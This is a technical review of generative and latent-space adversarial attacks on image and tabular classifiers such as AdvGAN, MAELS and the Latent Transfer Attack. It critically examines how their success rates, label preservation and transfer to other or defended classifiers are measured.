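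The classifier may mislabel some of these reconstructions without any attack. Maryam and colleagues exclude such cases by stopping their search if the classifier already mislabels the starting image. The success rate defined by He and colleagues counts every row that ends up with a wrong label, so it can include reconstruction errors. They also train new classifiers on reconstructed rows, and these lose between 0.3 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. But unlike the classifier under attack, these new classifiers can adapt to reconstruction errors during training.

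### Holes and bridges in latent space

VAE training pulls the code distribution of each input towards the prior $p(z)$. The codes of all $N$ training inputs together have the distribution

$$q(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(z|x_n)$$

and nothing forces this to match the prior everywhere. A hole is a region where $p(z)$ is substantial but $q(z)$ is almost zero. Because no training input maps there, training never compared the decoder's output in that region with a real image.

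Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, say that too little training data is one cause of holes, and that codes from the rare outer parts of the prior also tend to produce poor images. They tested how fragile decoders are by using PGD, without any classifier, to search for the limited change to a code that most altered the decoded image. This damaged the outputs of well-trained VAEs on digits, clothing and faces, so limiting the change to a code doesn't guarantee a good image. Autoencoders whose encoder gives a single code instead of a distribution were more robust.

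Many attackers also limit each number in the code to a range. Stutz and colleagues use −2 to 2, and Maryam and colleagues use the lowest and highest values that occurred in training. These limits keep the search out of the outer parts of the prior, but the search can still reach any hole within the limits.

Another problem arises when the real data form separate pieces. *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) summarises a theorem by Jang and colleagues that some of the decoder's outputs must lie off the data manifold if the codes come from fewer Gaussians than the data have pieces. An ordinary VAE has a single Gaussian prior, so this happens whenever the data have two or more pieces.

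A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose one class consists of numbers within 0.1 of −1 and the other of numbers within 0.1 of 1. The decoder maps a code $z$ to $10z$, cut off at −1 and 1. Because the decoder is continuous, its output takes every value between the two classes as $z$ moves from one to the other, and none of these values are real data. With a standard Gaussian prior, only about 7% of random codes decode to a number between −0.9 and 0.9, so random samples would make this decoder look fairly good.

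Unlike random sampling, latent search looks for a point where the classifier's label changes. If the classifier's boundary is at 0, a search that starts from $z=0.3$ and stops as soon as the label changes will return a number just below 0, in the gap between the classes. If it keeps going, it reaches −1, which is real data from the other class and which the classifier labels correctly. Neither result is an adversarial example, although both would count as successes.

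Stutz and colleagues train a separate decoder for each class, which removes the bridges between classes. A single class can still have several pieces, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. The bridge between those would be a 7 with a faint or partial bar, which would keep its label.

### Codes that cross into another class

Morlock and Wang came across label changes while testing a defence that uses a VAE to clean each digit before classification. They used an attack from Jalal and colleagues that searches for two codes whose decoded images are close in $L_2$ distance but receive different labels. Some of the resulting digits had plainly become other digits. In the example they print, the $L_2$ distance between the original and the altered digit is 3.82.

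Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the same distance, but the digit would still be easy to read. A distance limit that preserves the label under pixel noise can therefore be too loose for latent search, where the whole change goes into the digit's shape.

This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. If one in five digits had changed class, a classifier that read every digit correctly would score only 80%. The defence that Morlock and Wang started from was 44.4% accurate under this attack. Their own versions, which had done better against six pixel attacks, were between 38.6% and 43.5% accurate. Morlock and Wang suggest their versions may have scored lower because more digits changed class, but they did not count those digits.

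### Distance from a known manifold

Researchers can use FONTS, a dataset of synthetic letters built by Stutz and colleagues, to measure how far an image lies from the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues applied 112 random transformations to each letter in each font, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each transformation has two parameters for shift, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The program that draws the letters serves as the exact decoder.

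For an attacked image $\tilde{x}$, they look for the transformation that comes closest to reproducing it, keeping the font and letter fixed:

$$\tilde{z}=\arg\min_{z}\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\tilde{x}\|_2,\qquad \text{distance}=\|\tilde{x}-\mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z})\|_2$$

They did this for 4,377 ordinary adversarial examples made with PGD on the pixels. The closest letter was almost always the original test image, so the distance from the manifold was nearly the full size of the change. The attack moved the image off the manifold almost at a right angle. Examples found by latent search through the exact decoder have a distance of zero by construction.

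Stutz and colleagues attribute the right angle between pixel attacks and the manifold to the classifier's loss being flat along the manifold. But random noise would produce nearly the same angle. With the font and letter fixed, the manifold has 6 dimensions, while the image has 784. On average, less than 1% of the squared length of a random change lies along the manifold, so the changed image's distance from the manifold would be about 99.6% of the size of the change. The measurement shows that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but it is weak evidence that the flat loss is the reason.

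Stutz and colleagues tested adversarial examples made from the handwritten characters of EMNIST. For each example, they measured how much of the change from the original image could not be written as a combination of the directions from the original to the 50 nearest training images. This remainder was clearly larger for the 3,837 ordinary adversarial examples than for the 667 made by latent search. In a variant of the test that also included unaltered test images, the latent-search examples were sometimes hard to distinguish from those images, depending on the quality of the VAE-GAN.

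This is better evidence than the zero distance on FONTS, because the VAE-GAN that made the examples isn't used to measure them. But the test is lenient, because combining 50 images can also produce overlaid or half-erased characters that nobody would write, and these would have a distance of zero. A small distance also doesn't show that the label is unchanged.

Stutz and colleagues also have indirect evidence that latent search finds ordinary errors on real data. If it does, it should succeed less often against classifiers with lower test error. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, and the search's success rate fell along with test error on FONTS and EMNIST. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where they say the VAE-GAN's images were not close enough to real errors.

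### In-Distribution Success Rate

He and colleagues check their altered table rows with a statistical test. They measure how far the changed code $z+\delta$ lies from the training codes, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{MD}=\sqrt{(z+\delta-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z+\delta-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers in the code. A row is an outlier if the distance exceeds a cutoff meant to include 95% of ordinary codes. The In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR) then combines the attack success rate (ASR) with the outlier rate $\mathcal{O}_r$:

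$$\mathrm{IDSR}=\mathrm{ASR}\times(1-\mathcal{O}_r)$$

The table gives the percentage IDSR against a standard neural network, with the outlier rate in brackets. DeltaZ is a latent attack that multiplies each number in the code to flip its sign, and it works only with two classes.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | Latent, hard limit | DeltaZ | Latent, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.8 (78.2) | 20.8 (78.2) | 12.2 (79.4) | 50.0 (31.9) | 42.6 (16.5) |
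| Phishing | 0.0 (100) | 0.0 (100) | 21.0 (77.4) | 79.6 (3.6) | 80.6 (17.8) |
| German | 21.7 (78.0) | 70.4 (21.3) | 16.8 (7.4) | 8.1 (0.0) | 9.4 (0.0) |
| Electricity | 59.6 (0.0) | 62.6 (0.0) | 66.4 (9.3) | 64.6 (1.8) | 77.8 (3.0) |
| Pendigits | 77.0 (0.0) | 85.0 (0.5) | 61.8 (6.4) | – | 85.8 (5.5) |
| Covertype | 0.0 (100) | 0.0 (100) | 45.7 (46.3) | – | 56.7 (36.1) |

The margin-loss attack of He and colleagues has a very large advantage on Phishing and Covertype because every row that FGSM or PGD altered there was an outlier. On Electricity and Pendigits, FGSM and PGD produced almost no outliers, fewer than the margin-loss attack did. On the German data, PGD did much better than every latent attack.

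He and colleagues present the IDSR as the percentage of attacks that both succeed and stay within the data distribution. They could easily have counted these attacks directly, but they multiply the overall success rate by the overall percentage of rows that are not outliers. The product equals the percentage they describe only if successful attacks are outliers as often as failed ones. For the hard-limit attack on Adult, 59.2% of attacks succeeded and 79.4% of rows were outliers, so the true percentage could be anywhere from 0 to 20.6%, not necessarily the reported 12.2%.

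The cutoff may also be wrong. For Gaussian codes, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, but the published formula compares the unsquared distance with the chi-square value. For a code of 16 numbers, that value is 26.3, so the cutoff for the distance should be its square root, about 5.1. A typical code has a distance of about 4. If the experiments followed the published formula, a row counted as an outlier only when its distance was more than six times the typical one, and the true outlier rates would be higher than reported.

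A more basic problem is that the test is applied to the code, not the finished row. The margin-loss attack penalises large changes to the code, so it has an advantage on it. On the German data, none of the attack's rows counted as outliers, even though the decoder gets about a quarter of the category values wrong. The test also does not check whether the rows keep their labels.

### Asking people

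Dunn and colleagues paid online workers to label generated digits that had fooled a provably robust MNIST classifier. They collected 100 judgements for each combination of intended digit and target label, and mixed in images with known labels to catch careless answers. In the untargeted attack, 80% of the digits from the fine-tuned generator still had their intended label, compared with 66% of the misclassified digits from the generator before fine-tuning. For targeted attacks, the figures were 80% after fine-tuning and 58% before.

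These percentages cover only digits that the classifier got wrong, so they don't show that fine-tuning made the generator better at drawing the requested digit. Suppose an ordinary generator draws 1,000 digits. Ten show the wrong digit, which the classifier reads correctly, and the classifier misreads 20 others. Of these 30 apparent errors, 20 (67%) keep their intended label. Now suppose that after fine-tuning there are 500 apparent errors, and 80% of them keep their label. The other 100 show the wrong digit or an unclear one, ten times as many as before.

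Against an ordinary classifier, 90% of the misclassified digits from the fine-tuned generator kept their label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella with a similar pattern, in which inputs that made a high-quality system fail were more likely to be invalid than those that made a poor one fail. This makes sense because a better classifier makes fewer real errors, so more of the attacker's finds are bad images. Attack success rates measured without label checks are therefore least reliable for the most robust classifiers.

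Dunn and colleagues cite a success rate of 88.8% for the latent search of Song, Shu and colleagues and call it roughly comparable to their own 80%, but the procedures differ. The latent search looks for codes whose images fool the target but which a second classifier, built into the GAN's discriminator, labels as the intended digit. This removes many label changes before a person sees the images. The fine-tuned generator's images went to the workers without such a filter, so the nine-point difference doesn't show which attack preserves labels better.

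Checking generated examples can also remove nearly all of an attack's measured success. Dunn and colleagues describe a digit generator by Sharif and colleagues that succeeded 8.34% of the time against a strong classifier from 2017. The rate was 0.83% when counting only digits that people could probably read.

A generated digit can keep its label without looking like real data. Dunn and colleagues count any recognisable image as an adversarial example, even an unrealistic one. In a separate realism test, workers identified the generated digit far more often than chance, so many digits that kept their label were probably off the manifold.

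Maryam and colleagues searched the codes of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models with the same genetic algorithm and compared the results using 364 human assessors. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step. VAEs and GANs did well on MNIST and on the house numbers of SVHN. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their label than the other models did. This suggests that the weak results on faces and photographs come partly from the older generative models and not only from latent search.

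### Success rates without label checks

The fooling ratio that Ding and colleagues report for AdvFoolGen counts changed predictions and doesn't use true labels. If the classifier mislabels the original image and then labels the generated one correctly, that counts as a success.

An "attack" that replaced every CIFAR10 test image with another test image chosen at random would change the predicted label about 90% of the time, because the ten classes are equally common. AdvFoolGen's ratio on CIFAR10 was between 68.5% and 78.4%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, random replacement would change the predicted label about 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% to 97.7% for AdvFoolGen. Every replacement would be a real image, and on CIFAR10 the classifier would label most of them correctly.

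AdvFoolGen's loss penalises distance from the original image, so its outputs are not random replacements. But its fooling ratio counts every image whose prediction changes, whether the image still shows the original object, a different one, or nothing recognisable.

Multiplying this ratio by the fraction of fooling images that people still give the original label would give the rate of real adversarial examples. That fraction is unknown for AdvFoolGen. If it were 80%, as it was for the digits of Dunn and colleagues, AdvFoolGen's best CIFAR10 result would fall from 78.4% to about 63%. If half of the fooling images had no clear label, the result would be at most 39%.

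## Whether generated examples fool other classifiers

An attacker who can inspect only a surrogate model depends on transfer, meaning that examples made to fool the surrogate also fool the target. In published tests, the share of generated examples that fool another classifier has ranged from 1.3% to 99.9%. Many of the highest rates come from attacks that change the image a great deal. These rates can overstate transfer, because an image that no longer shows its original class will seem to fool almost every good classifier.

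### Errors that two classifiers do not share

In the example from the section on latent search, the real data lie on a line, with the true boundary at $z=0.5$ and positive labels to the right of it. Suppose classifier A puts its boundary at 0.52 and classifier B at 0.48. The point $z=0.51$ is positive, but A labels it negative, so it is an on-manifold adversarial example for A. B labels it correctly. A makes errors only between 0.50 and 0.52, and B only between 0.48 and 0.50, so even a perfect latent search against A would find nothing that fools B.

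Yang (2021), in *Generating adversarial examples without specifying a target model*, explains poor transfer similarly. Classifiers trained on the same data have boundaries close to the ideal one but not identical to it, so an example that crosses one classifier's boundary may not cross another's.

Now suppose a less accurate classifier has its boundary at 0.55, so it misclassifies points between 0.50 and 0.55. Every point that fools A also fools this classifier, but the point 0.54 fools only the less accurate one. Adversarial examples may therefore transfer better from an accurate classifier to a less accurate one than in the other direction.

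The result also depends on how far the search goes. Suppose a search against the less accurate classifier starts at $z=1$. If it stops as soon as that classifier's label changes, it ends just below 0.55, where A is still right. If it continues to 0.51, the point fools both. If it continues to 0.45, the point has crossed the true boundary, and all three classifiers correctly call it negative. Anyone who assumes the point is still positive would count three successful attacks.

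Attacks that leave the line have a different problem, which is that they may move another classifier's score in the wrong direction. The classifier in the original example had the score $x_1+5x_2-0.5$, but all its training data had $x_2=0$, so the data did not determine the factor 5. Another classifier could fit the same data with the score $x_1-5x_2-0.5$. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.3 at every point lowers the first classifier's score by 1.5 and raises the second's by 1.5, so an attack generator that learned this movement would be useless against the second classifier. Pixel attacks do sometimes transfer between real classifiers, so real classifiers must have more in common than these two.

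### The argument for smooth changes

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue that a decoder should make transfer easier. Gradient attacks on pixels tend to produce fine noise. Its effect depends on the classifier's architecture, and resizing or cropping the image can destroy it. A VAE decoder turns a small change in the code into an image change that is mostly low-frequency, so it varies smoothly from pixel to pixel. Shaar and colleagues expect classifiers with different architectures to react similarly to such changes.

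The two-dimensional example partly supports this. A decoder that can only generate points on the line cannot exploit the arbitrary coefficient of $x_2$, so the attack depends only on how each classifier divides the line. But A and B still divide it differently, and smoothness does not remove that difference.

The argument that smooth changes help adversarial examples transfer may not apply to attack generators. On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer found that their autoencoding networks removed much of a photograph's fine detail and replaced it with fine patterns that fooled the classifier. They had trained the whole network to fool one classifier, so its decoder could learn whatever patterns worked. The argument fits latent search better, because there the decoder's weights stay fixed.

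### Generators trained against one classifier

Baluja and Fischer tested one of their MNIST attacks on five classifiers. The attack was meant to make a classifier output a particular wrong digit, and it succeeded for 82.5% of images on the classifier used in training. On the other four, the rate was between 7.7% and 28.9%. One of those four differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights, but the attack succeeded on it only 15.7% of the time. The generator had apparently learned the peculiarities of one set of weights. These rates exclude images misclassified as a different wrong digit.

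When AdvGAN has no access to the target's weights, it trains against a copy of the target. Xiao and colleagues compared a copy trained once with one they kept correcting during the attack. The attacks were targeted and changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10. The table gives success rates against the target, in percent.

| Target classifier | Copy trained once | Copy corrected during the attack |
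|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture as the copy | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| MNIST, second architecture | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, third architecture | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-32 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3 | 81.8 |

Correcting the copy made a very large difference, especially on CIFAR10. In the line example, the attacker would submit $z=0.51$, learn that B still classifies it as positive, and move the copy's boundary towards B's. The generator's examples still have to transfer to the target because the generator receives gradients only from the copy, although Xiao and colleagues say that this version does not depend on transfer. The queries make transfer easier by improving the copy in the region that matters for the attack.

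Transfer was much worse when the target had been adversarially trained without the attacker's knowledge. On MNIST, AdvGAN's examples fooled such targets 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% for FGSM and an optimisation attack. The comparison favours AdvGAN because its surrogate had learned from the target's outputs, while the other two attacks used a separately trained classifier. On CIFAR10, AdvGAN's lead was only about 1 to 5 percentage points.

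Wang and colleagues report "moderate" transfer for AT-GAN, the fine-tuned GAN that stays close to its original generator. They attacked one classifier and tested the resulting images on another with a different architecture. The table compares AT-GAN with PGD and the latent search of Song, Shu and colleagues, with ranges covering three kinds of adversarial training.

| Data | Target | AT-GAN | Latent search | PGD |
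|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 65.3 | 23.8 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained | 17.2–27.9 | 20.1–20.8 | 4.1–6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Undefended | 58.0 | 39.2 | 84.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarially trained | 15.2–32.0 | 30.3–34.0 | 14.6–39.6 |
| Faces (gender) | Undefended | 63.7 | 9.6 | 18.3 |
| Faces (gender) | Adversarially trained | 15.4–17.6 | 21.5–38.8 | 3.1–4.3 |

On the undefended digit and clothing classifiers, PGD transferred much better than either generative attack. Against defended MNIST classifiers, both generative attacks transferred better than PGD, but the latent search figures look suspicious because they stay between 20% and 24% for all four MNIST targets, defended or not. If about a fifth of the images showed the wrong digit or no clear digit, every good classifier would produce roughly this result. Wang and colleagues warn that less realistic images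 from the other attacks in their comparison could transfer better. The same could apply to some of AT-GAN's images, because the transfer test assumes that they keep their intended labels. Images that don't match their intended labels don't explain why latent search on faces worked better against defended classifiers than against the undefended one.

### Training against several classifiers

A generator trained to fool several classifiers at once cannot rely on the peculiarities of one. Baluja and Fischer retrained their MNIST attack against three classifiers and tested it on the remaining two. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other. Larger changes to the image did not help transfer in this experiment. A stronger penalty on changes lowered success on all three training classifiers but raised it slightly on both new ones, to 37.9% and 70.2%.

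The generator still did much better on the three classifiers it had trained against, where it succeeded 83% to 94% of the time with the looser penalty. Most of its images fooled all three, but most fooled only one of the two new classifiers. Baluja and Fischer suggest that training against more classifiers might help further.

Yang's attack, AWTM, takes this further by varying the surrogate classifier throughout training. An encoder compresses the image, a generator turns it into an adversarial image, and a discriminator scores how realistic the result is. The surrogate has two alternatives for its convolutional part and two for its final part. Each batch passes through one randomly chosen part of each kind, so the generator is trained against four combinations. The attacker needs the target's training data but doesn't need to query the target.

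Yang tested the same set of images on three classifiers for each dataset. Yang also tested AdvGAN and FGSM using each classifier as the surrogate and the other two as targets. In the next table, each range for AdvGAN and FGSM covers the two surrogates other than the target.

| Target classifier | Accuracy on clean images | AWTM | AdvGAN | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 82.8 | 81.8 | 54.7–55.3 | 19.5–66.5 |
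| MNIST, LeNet | 96.3 | 77.8 | 43.3–70.6 | 8.2–29.6 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.2 | 38.5 | 8.9–16.7 | 1.6–6.8 |
| CIFAR10, small convolutional | 82.5 | 88.0 | 69.3–83.9 | 88.4–89.4 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-9 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 72.3–87.1 | 89.5–90.3 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-34 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 63.7–64.8 | 86.0–89.2 |

AWTM did best on all the MNIST targets, although Yang limited FGSM there to changes of 0.1 per pixel, a third of the limit that Xiao and colleagues used. On CIFAR10's colour photographs, FGSM, a one-step pixel attack from 2014, beat AWTM on every target with either surrogate, so varying the surrogate did not give AWTM an advantage there.

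AdvGAN's results mostly fit the idea that adversarial examples transfer better to less accurate classifiers. On MNIST, its examples fooled the target 55% to 71% of the time when the surrogate was more accurate than the target, and 9% to 43% of the time when it was less accurate. On CIFAR10, transfer was also better towards the less accurate classifier in two of the three pairs. Errors that the target makes even on clean images probably inflate some of these rates. For several attacks made against ResNet-18, the fully connected network misclassified 18% to 22% of the examples, hardly more than its 17.2% error rate on clean images. But such errors are too few to explain the whole gap between the two directions.

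AdvGAN's images transferred even less often to adversarially trained classifiers. In Yang's tests, 8.9% of the images made against the fully connected network fooled an undefended ResNet-18, and 1.3% fooled an adversarially trained one.

### MAELS

*Transcending Adversarial Perturbations* (Li, Jiang and Ma, 2024) reports some of the highest transfer rates for a generative attack. Its method, MAELS, trains a GAN with an encoder and divides the GAN's code into random noise, a class label, and two numbers that control visible features of the image. A second round of training adds a loss that rewards errors by a MobileNet-V2 classifier. To attack an image, the attacker keeps the noise and label fixed and moves the two numbers away from their original values in steps of 0.01 until MobileNet-V2 misclassifies the result.

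Li and colleagues tested the images on two other classifiers. They counted a transfer as successful only if the image fooled both MobileNet-V2 and the other classifier, so the transfer rate cannot exceed the success rate on MobileNet-V2. The last column gives the best of seven pixel attacks whose changes were, on average, no larger than those of MAELS.

| Data | Classifier | MAELS | Best pixel attack |
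|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MobileNet-V2 (surrogate) | 88.6 | 100 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 87.8 | 42.0 |
| MNIST | ResNeXt-50 | 86.9 | 66.6 |
| Steel defects | MobileNet-V2 (surrogate) | 86.0 | 100 |
| Steel defects | ResNet-18 | 76.0 | 56.3 |
| Steel defects | ResNeXt-50 | 71.1 | 66.3 |

About 99% of the digits that fooled MobileNet-V2 also fooled ResNet-18. Li and colleagues attribute this to their images staying closer to the real data and depending less on a particular classifier. Another possible reason is that many of the images had actually become different digits. The average change on MNIST had an $L_2$ norm of 15.86 in images of 64 by 64 pixels, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.25 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a gap in the lower left of a 0 widens until MobileNet-V2 classifies it as a 7, and a 0 with a large enough gap there does look like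 a 7. Li and colleagues don't report having people check the labels.

Their tests on defended versions of MobileNet-V2 make this explanation more plausible. With the full-sized changes, 87.3% of the MNIST attacks succeeded against an adversarially trained version and 86.5% against a version defended by distillation, which trains one network on another's softened outputs. The rates for these two and the three undefended classifiers were all between 86.5% and 88.6%. With smaller changes, the rates against the two defended versions fell to 27.0% and 25.9%. A search along the line would give these results, because stopping at the first error leaves it close to one classifier's boundary, while going much farther takes it to where all the classifiers agree.

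The rates for the steel images vary more between classifiers, so a general change in the images' true class is a less obvious explanation. But few people could tell whether an altered photograph of a steel defect still shows the same type of defect, so a useful label check would need a steel inspector.

Li and colleagues also describe the adversarial training in two ways. They list settings for training on PGD examples with an $L_2$ limit of 3, but they write that the network trained on MAELS images. If they used PGD examples, the result shows only that training on small pixel changes gives little protection against much larger changes of another kind.

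### The Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) of Shaar and colleagues is a latent search that uses the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The VAE's training covered a large and varied set of images, so the attacker doesn't have to train a generative model or have a separate one for each class. The search minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(t(\mathrm{dec}(z))),\,y\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|\tilde{x}_i-x_i|-\varepsilon,\,0\big),\qquad \tilde{x}=\mathrm{dec}(z)$$

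where $f$ is the surrogate, $t$ is a random transformation of the image, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The first term makes the surrogate's loss for the true label as large as possible. The second penalises pixel changes beyond $\varepsilon$, here 16/255, and $\lambda$ is 10.

The attack encodes a photograph at 256 by 256 pixels and then takes 150 steps with the Adam optimiser. At each step, it decodes the current code, makes four randomly resized and cropped copies of the result, and averages the surrogate's loss over them. The copies help because standard classifiers take smaller images, usually 224 by 224, and a change that works only at one size could disappear when the target resizes the image. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the code, which removes small artefacts.

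Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using each of three surrogates, and tested the results on nine classifiers, including the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 89.9%. DiffAttack, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model, averaged 51.1%. Among the pixel attacks in their table, P2FA has the highest listed average, 83.4%. The listed average for BFA, another pixel attack, is 82.7%, but the nine rates in its row average 83.9%, which would put it ahead of P2FA.

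All these averages include results on the surrogate, which don't measure transfer. Without them, LTA averages 88.7%, BFA 82.2%, P2FA 81.3% and DiffAttack 45.9%. LTA still leads the best pixel attack by about 6.5 percentage points.

Results differ greatly between kinds of target, which the overall average does not show. The next table separates convolutional classifiers from transformers and leaves out the surrogate. It also gives the mean PSNR, which is higher when the examples are closer to the original photographs.

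| Surrogate | Attack | Other convolutional classifiers | Transformers | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LTA | 90.9 | 86.5 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50 | P2FA | 94.5 | 68.1 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | BFA | 91.6 | 72.8 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffAttack | 50.0 | 41.9 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-152 | LTA | 91.2 | 91.7 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-152 | P2FA | 98.0 | 80.9 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-152 | BFA | 93.3 | 82.5 | 26.8 |
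| ResNet-152 | DiffAttack | 58.5 | 53.6 | 23.1 |
| VGG-16 | LTA | 99.3 | 97.2 | 18.8 |
| VGG-16 | P2FA | 80.9 | 46.0 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | BFA | 90.8 | 61.7 | 26.6 |
| VGG-16 | DiffAttack | 69.1 | 54.5 | 22.6 |

With the two ResNet surrogates, LTA fooled other convolutional classifiers less often than both pixel attacks did, but it fooled transformers much more often. With VGG-16, an older and simpler convolutional network, as the surrogate, LTA beat both pixel attacks by a wide margin on every classifier tested. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has more generic features, so changes that fool it affect many other classifiers. But the images made against VGG-16 also differ most from the originals.

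### How large LTA's changes are

LTA penalizes pixel changes beyond its limit but does not prevent them, so the attack can gain by exceeding the limit. If it moved every pixel value 0.02 beyond the limit, or about five brightness levels, the penalty would be $10\times0.02=0.2$. Lowering the surrogate's probability for the true label from 1% to 0.1% would improve the first term of the objective by 2.3, more than ten times as much.

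The PSNR figures confirm that it does. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{1}{r}$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square change. If no value changes by more than 16/255, then $r$ cannot exceed 16/255 either, and the PSNR must be at least 24.05 dB. LTA's mean with ResNet-50 is 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 20/255. With VGG-16 it is 18.75 dB, or about 29/255. The pixel attacks in the table all have averages above 26 dB.

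Part of the difference comes from the VAE and the rest from the attack. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack gives 25.98 dB, or a typical change of about 13/255, but this reconstruction fools the classifiers only about 10% of the time.

When Shaar and colleagues raised the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, the attack's average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. They conclude that smaller limits can give comparable transfer, but it is more likely that the penalty is too weak for the limit to matter much. Removing the penalty altogether gave a success rate of 90.3% and a PSNR of 22.06 dB, almost the same as the full attack.

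A comparison by pixel distance may be unfair to LTA, though, because a smooth change can be large without being conspicuous. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people 50 clean photographs and 50 from each of four attacks, and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of the clean photographs to be originals, 57.0% of DiffAttack's, 19.0% of LTA's, and 19.2% and 11.5% of those from the pixel attacks GI-FGSM and P2FA. LTA's images were no easier to detect than those of the two pixel attacks, but most people would notice something wrong with them. The study is small, and it does not show whether the images kept their labels, because a picture can look altered and still show the same object.

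### Whether smoothness explains LTA's transfer

Shaar and colleagues measured the frequencies in the changes to 100 images and found that LTA's changes were smoother than the other attacks'. This doesn't show that smoothness causes the transfer. Blurring the change to the code more strongly should make the change to the image even smoother, but it reduced the average success rate from 97.8% at the weakest setting to 82.3% at the strongest. Stronger blurring also made the changes smaller, which could explain the drop.

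They also tried removing parts of the attack. These averages are for ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Version of LTA | Average success | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search only | 96.8 | 19.9 |
| With random transformations | 98.1 | 19.3 |
| With blurring | 82.0 | 23.0 |
| With blurring and random transformations | 90.3 | 22.1 |
| Full attack | 89.9 | 22.3 |

Every version with a higher PSNR transferred less well. With blurring alone, LTA averaged 82.0%, slightly below BFA's 83.9%, even though its changes were still larger. The random transformations added 8 percentage points with blurring but only about 1 without it. Some of LTA's advantage therefore comes from these transformations, which an attacker could also use with pixel attacks.

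The size of the changes cannot explain everything, however. With ResNet-50, LTA made larger changes than P2FA, yet it did worse on other convolutional classifiers and 18 percentage points better on transformers. This is probably the best evidence that the kind of change matters, and that the decoder's changes depend less on features that only convolutional networks share. A proper test would let the pixel attacks make changes as large or as visible as LTA's, add the same random transformations, and compare them with LTA again on transformers.

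DiffAttack also shows that using a generative model does not ensure strong transfer. Its images were the most convincing in the user study, but they transferred the least of the attacks in the table when either ResNet was the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the search must also be designed to produce changes that work across architectures. They made these measurements themselves, running the public version of DiffAttack, a competitor to their own attack, with its recommended settings, which may favour image quality over transfer.

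LTA is also slow. It took 38 seconds per photograph on a V100 graphics card, compared with 2 seconds for BFA, 23 for P2FA and 68 for DiffAttack.

### Transfer to defended classifiers

Shaar and colleagues tested the same attacks against five defences. Three clean the image before classification. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove adversarial changes, and DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. The fourth, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The fifth is adversarial training. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the last column covers seven other attacks, including DiffAttack.

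| Defence | LTA | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6 | 40.9–46.5 |
| HGD | 91.3 | 25.2–77.4 |
| NRP | 77.3 | 37.7–57.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | 64.1 | 29.1–40.6 |
| DiffPure | 63.9 | 15.9–35.5 |

LTA was ahead in every case, and also with the other two surrogates. With VGG-16, it succeeded 74.4% of the time against adversarial training and 88.1% against DiffPure. Shaar and colleagues explain that a cleaning step has trouble separating smooth changes from the content of the photograph. This is plausible, since these defences mostly aim to remove noise. LTA's changes are also larger, which would make them harder to remove.

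The success rates against adversarially trained classifiers may overstate the attacks' effect. The seven attacks other than LTA all have rates between 41% and 47%, even though their rates against undefended classifiers vary widely. This narrow range suggests that many of the counted successes are mistakes the classifiers would have made without an attack. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers often mislabel clean photographs, and Shaar and colleagues do not give the error rate without an attack. If it were 40%, LTA would have caused errors on about 18 of every 100 photographs, rather than the 58 counted as successes.

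### Conditions for good and poor transfer

The clearest ways to improve transfer are to train the generator against more than one classifier or to keep updating the surrogate with the target's outputs. Baluja and Fischer roughly doubled their success rates on new classifiers by training against three instead of one, and Xiao and colleagues raised AdvGAN's success rate on CIFAR10 from about 10% to about 80% by updating the surrogate. Both kept the same kind of generator and did not deliberately make larger changes to the inputs.

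MAELS and LTA also transferred better when they changed the images more, but the higher rates are harder to trust because neither test had people label the attacked images. Large changes may have altered what some images show, so until people have labeled them, the rates are best read as upper limits on the share of real adversarial examples that transfer.

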